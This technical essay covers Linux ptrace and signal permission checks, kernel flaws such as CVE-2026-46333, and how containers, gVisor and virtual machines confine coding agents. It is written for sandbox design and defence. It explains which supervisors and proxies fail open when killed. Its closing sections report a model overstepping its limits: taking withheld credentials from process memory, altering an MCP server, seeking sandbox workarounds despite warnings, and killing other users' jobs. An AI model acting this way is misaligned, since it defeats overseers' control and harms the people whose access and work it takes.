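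A version under test in 2016 safely refused everyone access to processes without memory. In the mailing-list thread *[ISSUE] mm*, developers discussed how this stopped even privileged programs from reading some details of those processes, such as the exit code of a finished program. One participant thought it might be sensible to loosen that part of the check. The released version skipped the dumpable test for processes without memory, whether or not the caller was privileged.

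The same change by Biederman caused another problem, according to the commit message for Horn's 2019 fix. The change had removed an instruction that made the processor read a process's credentials before its dumpable flag. Without that instruction, as Horn (2019), in *[PATCH] ptrace*, explained, the kernel might combine the new credentials with an old flag, and a process that had just given up its privileges would then appear traceable.

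#### The 2020 proposal

Horn proposed a fix for the dying-process problem in October 2020. Horn (2020), in *[RFC PATCH 0/6] mm and ptrace*, pointed out that the kernel may run the tracing check on a process until it frees the process's last records, long after it releases the process's memory. In the first patch of the series, *[RFC PATCH 1/6] ptrace* (2020), he called the existing behavior "failing open" because the check allowed access when it lacked the information to decide. He warned that this could expose the open files of processes that had been non-dumpable. He proposed keeping the record that holds the flag and the namespace until the kernel had finished with the process.

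Kernel developers did not adopt the patch at the time, perhaps because Horn had described the exposure as potential and limited to some edge cases. But the problem was already more serious than in 2016. Linux 5.6, released earlier in 2020, had added pidfd_getfd, the call for copying another process's open files. It relied on the same check, so the same test was missing. All four of Qualys's exploits came after this call was added.

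#### Disclosure and repair

Qualys reported the flaw privately on 11 May 2026, and the kernel's developers published a fix on 14 May. Distributors normally get time to prepare updates before a flaw becomes widely known, but the public fix revealed this one. Qualys' *Logic bug in the Linux kernel's __ptrace_may_access() function* (2026), its first public notice, reported that somebody had released two exploits within hours. The firm withheld its full account until 20 May. By then, it explained in a follow-up message (2026), another researcher had already published a detailed analysis.

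Linus Torvalds wrote the fix. Before releasing a process's memory, the kernel now saves the last value of the dumpable flag in the process's own record. If the saved value doesn't permit tracing, the caller needs CAP_SYS_PTRACE. AlmaLinux's *ptrace*, a version of the fix for that distribution, summarizes the new rule as no longer trusting missing memory to be "dumpable enough". Cox's 2003 fix similarly kept a flag with both the process and its memory.

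The vulnerability database OSV lists the repaired releases as 7.0.8, 6.18.31, 6.12.89, 6.6.139, 6.1.173, 5.15.207 and 5.10.256. It also lists affected releases in the older series 3.16, 4.4, 4.8 and 4.9, which had received the 2016 change as an update. Distributions often add a fix to their own kernel without adopting a new version number, so an administrator should check the distributor's notice as well as the number.

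Horn and Christian Brauner, another kernel developer, then proposed replacing Torvalds's repair with an updated version of Horn's 2020 patch. Brauner acknowledged that Horn had identified this class of bug six years earlier. The updated patch preserves the user namespace as well as the flag, so the kernel can apply its usual test to a dying process.

#### The interim mitigation

Early advice on temporary defenses conflicted. Sam James (2026), who helped distributors prepare the fix, wrote on 15 May that restrictions on ptrace would not help, because the flaw affected more than the ptrace system call. He suggested blocking pidfd_getfd, which few programs depend on. He also mentioned preventing ordinary users from running one of the affected programs, but called this a very weak defense because other programs had the same problem.

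Qualys later recommended setting Yama's ptrace_scope to 2, and its explanation is more convincing. The flaw removed only the dumpable test, and the kernel still went on to consult its security modules for both ptrace and pidfd_getfd. Level 1 was not enough because it lets a process trace its descendants, and a setuid program that a user starts is a descendant of the user's shell. At level 2, an ordinary user's request fails even if it arrives while the target is shutting down.

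Qualys presented the setting as a temporary measure for machines that couldn't get the new kernel right away. Neither the setting nor the new kernel protects a secret that somebody has already copied. Qualys advised administrators to replace the machine's remote-login keys if untrusted people had been able to run programs on it, and to treat stored credentials as possibly exposed.

The same reasoning suggests that Landlock would still have protected processes outside an agent's domain, because its rule is also a security-module check and doesn't depend on the dumpable flag.

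### July 2026: checks under /proc without a lock

Horn returned to the tracing checks four days after the May fix. A process's permissions may change while it is starting a new program, so the kernel has a lock that can hold them steady. Horn (2026), in *[PATCH 0/2] proc*, found that many of the tracing checks for files under /proc did not take the lock. As a result, the kernel could check a process while it was running an ordinary program and then report on it after it had switched to a setuid program.

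His first patch fixes CVE-2026-64371. It corrects six functions that report, among other things, a process's status, the files it has mapped into memory and the namespaces it belongs to. Most now take the lock before the check and hold it while they collect the information. Horn (2026), in *[PATCH 1/2] proc* traced the error to a 2009 change meant to stop /proc from leaking information to unprivileged users. That change added the check without a way to keep the permissions from changing.

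Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64371 kernel* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity. The flaw can expose private information, but the public description doesn't indicate that an attacker could use it to take control of a process.

The second patch became CVE-2026-64375, which the kernel's developers published on the same day, 25 July. It concerns the /proc entries that link to a process's open files. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64375* (2026) records that the kernel looked up the process by its number, checked it, and then looked up the number again to get the file. The second lookup might not find a process in the same state. The repaired code looks up the process once, locks it, checks it and then follows the link.

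Horn wrote that the two patches covered only the easy cases and that he would probably deal with the harder ones later, unless someone else did. So administrators who have installed both can expect more corrections to these files.

### Why the same mistakes recur

The kernel must make a single decision about a process whose permissions may be changing. In 2001 a process gained privileges between the check and the result. In 2003 a helper was checked before it became the administrator, and in 2026 a process lost the flag that recorded its history. The 2019 flaw left a longer opening than these, because the kernel stored a wrong answer and kept using it after the parent had changed. Shortening the vulnerable period, as the first 2001 patch did, still lets an attacker try again. The fixes that lasted either stopped permissions from changing during the check or preserved the information the check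 needed.

New features have also led to old checks being used for more than their designers intended. The dumpable flag originally controlled core dumps, and Torvalds wrote in his 2026 fix that controlling access to processes without memory was "not what this flag was designed for". The addition of pidfd_getfd turned a gap in that check into a way to take open files. Seccomp filters had a similar problem because ptrace could already alter system calls.

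An error in the shared check affects every debugging interface that relies on it. This is a good reason to keep a second, independent restriction such as Yama or Landlock, even where the shared check should be enough.

Some of the flaws came from attempts to improve security. The 2009 change to /proc was meant to stop leaks, and Biederman's 2016 change fixed a namespace problem but created two others. Distributors backported the 2016 change to older kernels because it was a security fix, so staying on an old, well-maintained series did not protect anyone from the new problems.

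### Which flaws defeated a sandbox

The seccomp ordering problem is the only flaw described here that a source calls an escape. It let a program inside the filter make calls the filter was meant to block, without first gaining administrator privileges.

The flaws of 2001, 2003 and 2019 and CVE-2026-46333 let a user who could already run programs on a machine gain privileges or access protected data. Severity scores include an entry called scope, which records whether a flaw lets an attacker affect something beyond the part of the system whose security rules failed. Ubuntu lists scope as "unchanged" for CVE-2019-13272, and OSV does the same for CVE-2026-46333. The scorers therefore did not count either flaw as crossing a boundary, but this doesn't prove that a container would have stopped either one.

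For a coding agent, the effect depends on what was confining it. If the only limit was an ordinary user account, administrator access would remove it completely. If the agent was in a container with its own user and process-number namespaces, it might find no suitable privileged process to inspect, and becoming administrator inside the container would not by itself give it the same power outside.

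## What a debugger can reach from a container or virtual machine

On Linux, a container is a group of ordinary processes that the host's kernel confines with namespaces, a seccomp filter and other limits. The kernel applies the usual tracing check to a debugger inside the container. But the debugger may be unable to refer to a process outside it, and any privileges the debugger has may not apply there. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which has no record of the host's processes.

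### How namespaces limit a container

A process namespace gives its members their own process numbers, starting at 1. According to *pid_namespaces(7)* in the Linux man-pages, a process can target by number only the processes in its own namespace and in any namespaces nested inside it. Linux gives each process a separate number in each namespace where it is visible. A test server might be number 12 to an agent in the same container and number 48210 to the developer on the host. The developer can attach a debugger to the server if permissions allow it, but the agent can't attach one to the developer's browser on the host, because the browser has no number in the container's namespace.

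Linux fixes a process's namespace when it creates the process, so the process can't move to an outer namespace. It can put its children only in the same namespace or a deeper one.

The /proc directory lists the processes visible in the PID namespace of the process that mounted it, even when a process in another namespace reads it. Container software therefore normally mounts a new /proc for each container. If a developer shares the host's /proc with a container instead, the agent can find the host's processes there, and only the kernel's permission checks protect their environment and memory files.

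User namespaces limit where a process's privileges apply, so an agent can be root in its container but have only an ordinary user's privileges on the host. According to *user_namespaces(7)*, its capabilities also apply in any user namespaces nested inside its own. Some operations, such as loading a kernel module or setting the system clock, affect resources that don't belong to any namespace, so they require privileges in the outermost user namespace.

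Docker containers don't get their own user namespace by default. Evans, in *Why strace doesn't work in Docker*, compared the user namespace identifiers inside and outside a container on her laptop and found they matched, so root in the container was the same user as root on the host. Docker instead limits what that user can do through measures such as the process namespace, a reduced set of capabilities and the seccomp filter.

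### What changes when a container shares the host's process namespace

An administrator can start a container in the host's process namespace, for example to run a tool that monitors every process. An agent in such a container can refer to any process on the machine by its ID, but it can inspect one only if the rest of the kernel's check allows it.

If the container has its own user namespace, the kernel still won't let the agent attach to the host's programs, because the agent has no capabilities in the namespace where they run. Otherwise, the result depends on the container's user ID. Developers often run a container under their own ID so that they own the files it creates. The agent then has the same IDs as the developer's editor and browser, so the kernel lets it attach to either one if that program is dumpable, unless Yama or another security module blocks it.

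If the agent instead runs as the container's administrator, the kernel refuses it access to the developer's programs because their user IDs don't match. The kernel also refuses it access to the host's system services, which usually have capabilities that Docker has removed from the container. But if the developer also grants CAP_SYS_PTRACE, the agent can pass the kernel's basic tests for any process on the host, and only an optional security module might stop it.

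### How Docker came to allow ptrace

Docker's default seccomp filter lists the system calls that a container may make and blocks the rest. In Docker 1.10 and 1.11, the list was fixed and did not include ptrace, so debuggers didn't work even if an administrator granted the container CAP_SYS_PTRACE. Docker's manual suggested writing a custom filter or running the container without one.

In 2016, Cormack's *Align default seccomp profile with selected capabilities* made Docker's default seccomp filter depend on the capabilities an administrator grants. He worried that users who still couldn't use ptrace after granting the capability would "probably disable seccomp" or run the container in privileged mode, which removes most of Docker's restrictions. From Docker 1.12, granting CAP_SYS_PTRACE also allowed ptrace, the two system calls that read and write another process's memory, and kcmp, which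 tests whether two processes share a resource.

The change made it easier to give a container more privileges but left the rest of the filter in place. Cormack noted that a container with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a very broad capability, could now make fewer system calls than it could with no filter. He still advised against granting CAP_SYS_ADMIN because it gives full access to the host.

Privileged mode can remove far more protection than a debugger requires. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined five products that run AI-written code and found that one, Daytona, always started its containers in this mode, which turned off Docker's default filter. To restore the filter, an operator would have had to change Daytona's source code, and the same was true of four of the other six protections in the study. Daytona may have had reasons unrelated to debugging, but the result is what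 Cormack wanted to avoid.

Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people for *SideKernel* and found that fewer than 40% of the 68 who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Respondents complained about setting up the environment and sharing files with it. Prasakis recruited them mostly from a professional network, a startup community and a university course, and treats the results as anecdotal. Still, the results support Cormack's concern that people will avoid protection that gets in their way.

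In November 2018, Tiigi (*seccomp*, 2018) changed Docker to allow ptrace by default on Linux 4.8 and later, on the grounds that those kernels had "fixed the ptrace security issues". The main issue was that a tracer could alter a system call after the filter had approved it. The patch let a filter rule specify a minimum kernel version, so Docker could keep blocking ptrace on older kernels. According to Evans, the change reached users in Docker 19.03.

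Docker's current documentation still lists the two calls for reading and writing another process's memory as blocked, and adds that removing CAP_SYS_PTRACE from containers already blocks them. Removing it does block access to other users' processes, but a process doesn't need the capability to read the memory of an ordinary program running under its own user ID. Blocking the calls as well seems to add little protection, since a debugger can read and change the same memory through ptrace, and it may slow down or break tools that rely on these faster calls.

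Docker has become stricter about other parts of the kernel. It blocks io_uring, a set of calls for fast input and output, because attackers could exploit flaws in it to break out of containers. It also blocks the kernel's cryptographic interface because of CVE-2026-31431, a flaw that let a program gain privileges inside a container.

### Permission to call ptrace and permission over a target

A debugger in a container can trace a process only if the seccomp filter allows the ptrace call and the kernel's tracing check allows access to that process. The filter can read the process ID in the call, but it can't look up who owns the process or what it contains. When Docker allowed the call, the tracing check still limited which processes a container could access. Granting CAP_SYS_PTRACE gives much broader access because it overrides most of that check.

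Evans showed that permission to call ptrace is separate from the CAP_SYS_PTRACE capability. She was trying to use strace, which relies on ptrace to log a program's system calls. On her own machine, she could trace her own programs without any capabilities. Inside a container, strace failed until she granted CAP_SYS_PTRACE, but it kept working after she removed the capability from the process. It had needed only the change that the grant made to the container's system-call filter.

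On current versions of Docker and Linux, an agent can usually start a test program under a debugger without the CAP_SYS_PTRACE capability. Attaching to a program that is already running may still fail, because the host's Yama setting also applies inside containers. Granting CAP_SYS_PTRACE can get around this, but the agent could then inspect every other process in the container, including any proxy that holds a real API key.

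In a default Docker container, CAP_SYS_PTRACE would also apply to the host's processes, because they are in the same user namespace as the container. The agent still can't attach a debugger to them, because the container's separate process namespace gives it no process IDs for them. A developer who has granted the capability and later shares the host's process namespace with the container, perhaps for an unrelated monitoring task, removes that limit.

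### Three possible boundaries

A developer can run an agent in a container that uses the host's kernel directly, in a container that uses gVisor, or in a virtual machine. gVisor is an open-source program that handles most of the kernel's work for sandboxed programs.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that handles ptrace | The host's | gVisor's own | The virtual machine's |
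| What a serious flaw in that kernel exposes | Potentially the whole host | The sandbox; reaching the host takes another flaw | The virtual machine; reaching the host takes another flaw |
| Main cost in speed | Very little | Slower system calls | Startup time and reserved memory |
| Debugger compatibility | Same as on the host, if the filter allows it | Most of ptrace, but no hardware performance counters | Full for programs inside, none for the host's programs |
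| What security tools on the host can see | Each process | gVisor, but not the individual programs | One opaque process |

### An ordinary container

In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles every ptrace call. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Daytona's container reported the same kernel version as the host. Any kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger is therefore present in the container until someone updates the host, though Docker's filter may block the calls needed to reach it.

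The damage depends on the type of flaw. The container's namespaces may leave an attacker using CVE-2026-46333 without a suitable target. A flaw that gives an attacker control of the kernel is worse, because the kernel enforces the namespaces and filters, and the attacker could disable them.

A container also reveals more about the host machine than a virtual machine does. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran 28 tests for information about the host and found ten leaks in Daytona's container, including the serial numbers of the disks. gVisor leaked two details, and the three virtual machine products leaked one in total. These details identify the hardware and don't include passwords, but a sandbox's owner may still want to hide them.

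Ordinary containers have the advantage of being fast and compatible. Their programs run directly on the host's kernel, and a debugger works much as it would outside the container. Security software on the host can monitor the container's processes individually, so it may detect one program attaching to another.

### gVisor

The part of gVisor that acts as a kernel, called the Sentry, runs on the host as an ordinary program and intercepts the system calls of everything in the sandbox. gVisor's introduction for security researchers explains that the Sentry never passes a call through to Linux. It has its own versions of Linux's features, written in Go, and makes a limited set of its own requests to the host.

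When a debugger in the sandbox calls ptrace, the Sentry looks up the target in its own process table. That table contains only the sandbox's processes, so the debugger can't target any process on the host. Likewise, a tool that lists the host's processes won't show the programs in the sandbox.

Flaws in Linux's tracing check don't automatically affect gVisor, because the Sentry uses different code. A flaw in the Sentry's own ptrace code might still expose other programs in the same sandbox. To reach the host, an attacker would also need to get past the restrictions on the Sentry, which has few capabilities and runs under a seccomp filter that, according to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, allows 84 system calls. gVisor can't prevent an agent from misusing files or connections the developer gave it, and it doesn't protect against attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behavior.

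gVisor itself used to rely on the host's ptrace call to intercept system calls. An older kind of sandbox also did this, but let the kernel run each call after a tracer had approved it. gVisor's *Security Model* points out that another thread could change the request between the approval and the call. gVisor avoided this by having the Sentry carry out the request itself, so the traced process never completed a call in the host's kernel.

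gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) introduced a replacement for the ptrace method, which uses seccomp to intercept calls and is now the default. It doesn't need virtualization hardware, so it suits servers that are themselves virtual machines. gVisor's other method, which uses Linux's support for virtual machines, slows down noticeably there.

gVisor (2021) explained in a post about its use at the financial company Ant that some system calls are slow by design. The slowest need help from a second process that manages the sandbox's files. Programs that mostly calculate make few system calls and should lose little speed. A debugger may lose more, since it makes several calls each time it pauses and examines a program. gVisor's *Performance Guide* separates overhead that follows from the design, which will remain, from overhead caused by less optimized code, which the developers can reduce.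 For example, gVisor's network code uses more processor time than more mature implementations do.

Most debuggers should work in gVisor, which supports ptrace except for two options and fully supports the calls that read and write another process's memory. Its compatibility table lists full or partial support for 274 of Linux's 350 system calls. gVisor doesn't support performance counters, so an agent can't use them to find out why a program is slow.

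Compatibility problems seem to be uncommon. The Chinese technology company Tencent uses gVisor sandboxes to train agents to fix bugs in real software. gVisor (2026) reported that compatibility problems affected about 1.7% of Tencent's test cases before its engineers resolved them. Such problems may be a minor inconvenience to one developer, but they matter more when an agent can't tell whether its code or the sandbox caused a test to fail.

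Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in claude.ai, its chat product. The code runs on Anthropic's servers in a container with a temporary filesystem for each session, and has no access to the user's computer. The boundary protects Anthropic's systems and separates its customers from each other. Claude can debug a program it has written there, but not one running on the user's laptop.

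### A virtual machine

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, the guest kernel, which handles ptrace and keeps its own list of processes. A debugger inside the machine can trace whatever the guest's rules allow, which is every program if the agent is the guest's administrator, but it has no way to specify a process on the host. Even an attacker who controls the guest kernel needs another flaw to escape, usually in the software that simulates the machine's hardware or in the host's support for virtualization.

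Claude Cowork's virtual machine runs on the user's computer, using Apple's virtualization framework on macOS and the equivalent service on Windows. The guest runs Linux with its own filesystem and process table. The only host files it can access are those in the user's chosen workspace and a folder of Claude's settings. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain.

Anthropic originally ran Cowork's harness inside the virtual machine too, so no process outside could grant an exception to the sandbox. Claude Code does have such a process, and a malicious prompt or a careless approval could lead it to run a command outside the sandbox. But Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the harness to the host to let Claude still respond and help with the problem.

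Anthropic says moving the harness out of the virtual machine had little effect on security because the virtual machine still limits the code that the agent runs. The move has one clear benefit for debugging access, which is that a debugger inside the guest can't attach to the harness, even with full control of the guest, because the harness is no longer in the guest's process table. The code can still influence the harness through the output it returns.

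According to Anthropic, four of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms depend on the guest's kernel, and the other two would survive if the agent became the guest's administrator. Anthropic also runs a proxy inside the guest, which it added after someone showed that Claude could be tricked into uploading files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry that virtual machine's session token. Because the proxy shares a kernel with the agent's code, its security still depends on the guest's tracing rules.

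Isolation also hides activity from the people responsible for the computer. Companies often install security software on employees' machines to detect suspicious behavior. Anthropic found that this software detects Cowork only as a single virtual machine process and can't inspect the programs inside. Administrators can export event logs afterward, which Anthropic acknowledges isn't the same as live monitoring. gVisor has a similar problem, although its monitoring feature can report what happens in the sandbox.

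A virtual machine also has to start a complete kernel and usually reserves memory that the host could otherwise use. Products such as E2B reduce this overhead with microVMs, small virtual machines with a minimal Linux kernel. But a Linux guest can't run a Mac application, so an agent needs either a macOS virtual machine or some access to the host to debug one.

The guest's kernel needs its own updates, because updating the host does not repair it. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov published their results on 24 May 2026, ten days after the fix for CVE-2026-46333, the guest kernels in all three virtual machine products had older version numbers than the repaired releases. Vendors had had little time to update them, and a vendor may also add a fix without changing the version number. An agent that exploited the flaw in one of these guests could have become administrator of that guest, but not of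 the host.

### Whether a virtual machine is safer than gVisor

gVisor's developers call virtual machines the "gold standard" for isolation, but they don't accept that using virtualization hardware makes a system safer in itself. The code that simulates devices can be more complex than a system call, and the programs that support a virtual machine often run without a sandbox of their own.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's measurements support this point. E2B used a filter to limit its virtual machine software to 55 host system calls, fewer than gVisor's 84. Another virtual machine product, microsandbox, had no such filter. A third, Arrakis, let ordinary programs in the guest use the host's virtualization features, which gave them more code to attack. The study measured how much of the host each product exposed but did not test whether anyone could escape.

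When an agent can use a debugger, gVisor or a virtual machine is a much stronger boundary than an ordinary container, because a mistake in the host's tracing check doesn't by itself give the agent access to the host's processes. Anthropic reports that gVisor and its virtual machine software have both been dependable, and that the failures came from components the company had built around them.

These boundaries don't control what happens over a connection the developer has allowed. Many programming languages have debuggers that accept commands through a network port. If a program on the host opens such a port and the sandbox can connect to it, the agent can debug that program without calling ptrace.

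## What follows when an agent can kill processes

An agent can kill a process by sending it a signal, and Linux allows signals much more freely than inspection. An agent that can't read its network proxy's memory may still be able to kill the proxy. Whether that weakens the sandbox depends on what the killed process was doing and what the kernel does after it exits.

### Why agents need to stop processes

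When a test hangs, an agent that can't end it has to wait for a timeout or for the developer. Leftover servers can also get in the way. Normally only one program can listen on a numbered port at a time, so an old copy of a server can prevent a new one from starting. The old copy may also keep answering requests with old code, which makes a correct fix look like a failure. *Claude Code Spotted a Stale Node Process Mid-Session* describes Claude Code noticing a leftover process of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, and offering to end it.

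Sometimes the agent itself starts the unwanted processes. In *Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug*, Kaul describes Claude Code starting so many that it risked exhausting the machine's resources. Kaul wrote a wrapper that capped the number of processes, which kept the machine usable the next time the bug occurred. A cap doesn't remove processes that already exist, so someone still has to stop them.

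The agent's processes often run alongside similar ones that the developer needs. In *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal*, a user describes keeping four or five terminals open just for the servers that an application needs during testing. An agent that frees a port by stopping every process with the same program name may end all of those servers. If that name is `node` and the agent's harness runs on Node.js, the agent may end its own harness too.

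### Who may send a signal

According to *kill(2)*, the manual page for the system call that sends signals, the sender needs either CAP_KILL in the target's user namespace or a real or effective user ID that equals the target's real or saved user ID. For the signal that resumes a paused process, it is enough for both processes to belong to the same session, which usually consists of the processes started from one terminal.

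One matching ID is therefore enough to kill a process. To inspect it, the caller has to match all of the target's user and group IDs and then pass the later tests. A developer who starts a setuid program can kill it as long as it keeps the developer's real ID, but can't attach a debugger to it. This seems reasonable, because people need to be able to stop programs they started, and killing a program doesn't reveal its memory or give the caller its permissions.

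As a result, several protections against debugging do not stop an agent from killing a process. In the table, the agent has no kernel capabilities over the target and, except in the first row, runs under the same user ID as the target.

| Protection | Prevents attaching | Prevents killing |
|---|---|---|
| Target runs under a different user ID | Yes | Yes |
| Target has cleared its dumpable flag | Yes | No |
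| Yama at level 1 | Yes, unless the target is a descendant or has made an exception | No |
| Agent has its own user namespace | Yes, for programs outside | No |
| Agent has its own process namespace | Yes, for programs outside | Yes, for programs outside |
| Agent is in a Landlock domain | Yes, for programs outside | Only if the domain restricts signals |

A user namespace doesn't protect the developer's programs from signals, because the kernel compares the underlying accounts. A shell may be the administrator inside its namespace, but if it runs under the developer's account outside, it can signal any of the developer's programs for which it has a process number.

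A single request can also signal a group of processes or every process the sender has permission to signal. In the second case, Linux excludes the sender and process 1, which starts and manages the other processes. A request to a group succeeds if the kernel delivers at least one signal, so an agent can't conclude from a success that the whole group has stopped.

An agent can also kill the wrong process because Linux reuses process numbers. *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the manual page for a way of supervising system calls, warns supervisors that a number may refer to an unrelated process after the original one exits. If an agent noted a server's number an hour ago and the server has since exited, using that number could kill something else.

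### Lost work, lost services and lost supervisors

The most common harm is probably lost work. A program can save its files when it receives a request to exit, but the kill signal gives it no chance to. An agent should therefore send the request first and use the kill signal only if the process doesn't exit. Losing an hour of unsaved edits may be very annoying for a developer, but it doesn't give the agent any new access.

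Killing a process can also disrupt other people's work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a researcher asking an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation running on a server because it no longer produced useful results. The model took down all similar evaluations, including those of every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful.

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model, and some of the others involved inspecting processes. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its assigned tasks by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. In its short account of the evaluation jobs, the company doesn't specify whether the model sent signals or used some other control, and doesn't mention the model getting past a permission check. Most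 likely, the model had permission to stop everyone's jobs. The warnings didn't limit the damage, but separate permissions for each researcher's jobs would have confined it to one person's work.

Neither of these harms loosens the agent's sandbox. Killing a process can loosen it only if that process was supervising the agent and the limit it enforced disappears when it ends.

### Limits that remain in the kernel

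On Linux, a harness typically sets up a sandbox with a small launcher program, such as bubblewrap, which Anthropic uses for Claude Code. The kernel enforces the limits that the launcher sets, so killing the launcher doesn't remove them.

Child processes inherit Landlock domains and seccomp filters. According to *seccomp(2)*, the filters also remain in place when a process replaces itself with a new program. A process also stays in its namespaces after its launcher exits, so it doesn't regain access to the developer's network or process list.

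If the first process in a PID namespace exits, the kernel kills all the others and refuses to create new ones there, according to *pid_namespaces(7)*. A harness can therefore clean up after an agent by killing that one process from outside, which also ends any hung tests and any servers the agent left running.

If the harness dies, a test server it left running keeps its existing limits. The harness can no longer show permission prompts, but the model can't request new commands either. When the harness restarts, it must apply the sandbox again, because the kernel's limits cover only the processes already sandboxed and their descendants.

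### Limits that depend on a running supervisor

Some limits rely on a running program to decide what to allow. If that program exits, the limit can fail open (the agent's processes continue without it) or fail closed (they lose access or stop), depending on the design.

A tracer can guard a program by pausing it at each system call and allowing or blocking the call. Such a guard fails open by default. According to the Linux man-pages, if the tracer dies, the kernel detaches its tracees and normally restarts them, so they keep running with no guard. Since Linux 3.8, a tracer has been able to set PTRACE_O_EXITKILL, an option that makes the kernel kill the tracee when the tracer exits. Oleg Nesterov, who wrote the option, explained that without it a tracee would continue "in potentially unsafe mode".

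The tracer has to set this option for each tracee. New child processes inherit it only if the tracer has also enabled automatic attachment to them. If a guard doesn't enable this, the children would be untraced from the start and would keep running after the guard exits.

A seccomp filter can instead refer selected system calls to a tracer. According to the Linux kernel documentation, if no tracer is present, the kernel returns an error without carrying out the call. The process keeps running and can still make any call that the filter allows outright.

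Newer filters can refer a call to a supervisor that isn't a tracer. The kernel holds the call until the supervisor answers, so a slow or paused supervisor delays the call but doesn't let it through. If the supervisor exits, as in the example program in *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the next call referred to it fails with the error "Function not implemented", which programs normally receive when the kernel lacks a feature. An agent could easily misread this as a compatibility problem and waste time trying to fix it.

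Although this mechanism fails closed, according to the same manual page nobody should use it to enforce a security policy, because an attacker may change a call's arguments after the supervisor approves it. It is meant to let a privileged supervisor do something for a program that the program couldn't do alone, such as mounting a filesystem for a container. If that supervisor dies, the program loses the help and gains no new power.

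A network proxy fails closed if it is the only route out of a sandbox, because killing it cuts off network access. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code on Linux have only this route. Their traffic reaches the proxy through a relay called socat, so killing the relay would also cut them off. Docker's *Network policies* describes a similar arrangement for agent sandboxes. The proxy runs on the host, and Docker blocks connections to outside services over protocols that the proxy doesn't handle.

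This protection works because there is no direct route to the network. If a harness only sets environment variables that point programs to the proxy, a program can ignore them and connect directly when the proxy dies.

Missing or damaged settings can have the same effect as a missing proxy. viyatb-oai (2026), in *linux sandbox*, changed Codex's macOS sandbox to fail closed when the proxy settings are malformed. In Anthropic's open-source Sandbox Runtime, a policy with no allowed sites should have blocked all outside traffic, but GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records that the runtime didn't properly enforce this limit. The flaw, fixed in version 0.0.16, exposed users who had chosen the strictest policy. Although no supervisor had died, the flaw is a good reason to test a sandbox with its proxy stopped and its list of allowed sites empty.

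Failing closed can also lead people to bypass the protection. If the proxy dies during a package installation, the developer sees a network error and may approve running the command outside the sandbox. A harness that reports the dead proxy, or restarts it with the same rules, gives the developer less reason to bypass the sandbox.

Programs that only watch an agent are harder to make safe in this way. A monitor might read the agent's logs and end the session when something looks wrong. The agent's commands don't pass through the monitor, so they still run if it stops. The simplest remedy is to run the monitor where the agent can't signal it. The harness can also check that the monitor is still working and end the session if it isn't.

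### Letting an agent stop only its own processes

An agent can end its own hung tests without having permission to kill the developer's programs. Running the agent under a separate user ID enforces this limit, because a process without special privileges can normally signal only processes that run under its own user ID. The drawback is that the developer then needs administrator privileges, or a helper that has them, to stop the agent's processes.

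A process namespace avoids this drawback. The agent has no process IDs for the developer's processes, so it can't signal them, but the developer can still signal the agent's. Even a privileged agent can't kill the namespace's first process from inside it, because that process receives only the signals it has handlers for. This prevents the agent from accidentally ending its whole session.

The harness should keep one PID namespace for the whole session. If it creates a new one for every command, a server started in the background dies when the namespace's first process exits. If the agent and the developer share a network, the agent may also find a port taken by a server that the developer started. The agent can't see that server's process, so it has to use another port or ask the developer.

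Landlock can restrict signals without hiding any processes. At first it didn't restrict them, and Fahimi (2024), in *[PATCH v2 0/4] Landlock*, pointed out that a sandboxed process could kill processes outside its sandbox. The sixth version of Landlock's interface added an option that lets a process signal only processes in its own domain or one nested inside it. An agent under this rule can still see that the developer's server is running and ask the developer to stop it.

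According to Salaün, a sandbox can't add exceptions to the signal rule. If the agent needs to have one particular server outside the domain restarted, the harness has to restart it on request. This is safer than letting the agent send signals itself, because the harness can check which server the agent is asking for and start the replacement with the right settings.

The harness also has to check that the kernel supports the option. Salaün's sample code drops any restriction that an older kernel doesn't support and applies the rest. If the harness did the same on a kernel with an early version of Landlock, the agent couldn't inspect the proxy but could still kill it.

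## What coding agents have done with access to other processes

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes several cases in which the model took credentials from the memory of other processes. These happened while Anthropic's own staff were using early versions of the model, which also shut down other researchers' evaluation jobs.

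### What the model obtained

The model took credentials for messaging services, source control (the systems that store a project's code and its history) and Anthropic's API, which programs use to access the company's models. Anthropic had deliberately withheld all of these credentials, so taking them fits the definition of a sandbox escape. The company doesn't report what the model did with them or what each one permitted. A source-control credential, for instance, might allow changes to a single test project or to everything an employee works on.

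In another case, the model altered a running MCP server to try to change the outside address it sent data to. Anthropic doesn't specify whether any data went to the new address. Altering a helper process can do harm that reading its memory can't, because other programs may rely on it with no sign that it has changed.

The model also used process data to look for ways around sandboxes and to try to gain more permissions, occasionally after the harness had explicitly warned it not to work around the obstacle. The kernel doesn't enforce such a warning, which is only text that the model reads.

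Anthropic mentions no kernel flaw in its account of these cases, so the tracing check probably worked as designed and allowed the access. If so, a kernel update would not have prevented the incidents.

### A session in which the model lacked a credential

Anthropic describes one session as representative. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature showing who had made it. The environment didn't contain the signing credentials, and the model told the user so. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for credentials in several places and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the process supervising it. Anthropic doesn't say whether this last attempt succeeded.

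The model's first response was right. The user replied with surprise, and perhaps some impatience, but did not provide a credential or permission to look for one. A developer could easily write the same reply without imagining that the agent would search other processes.

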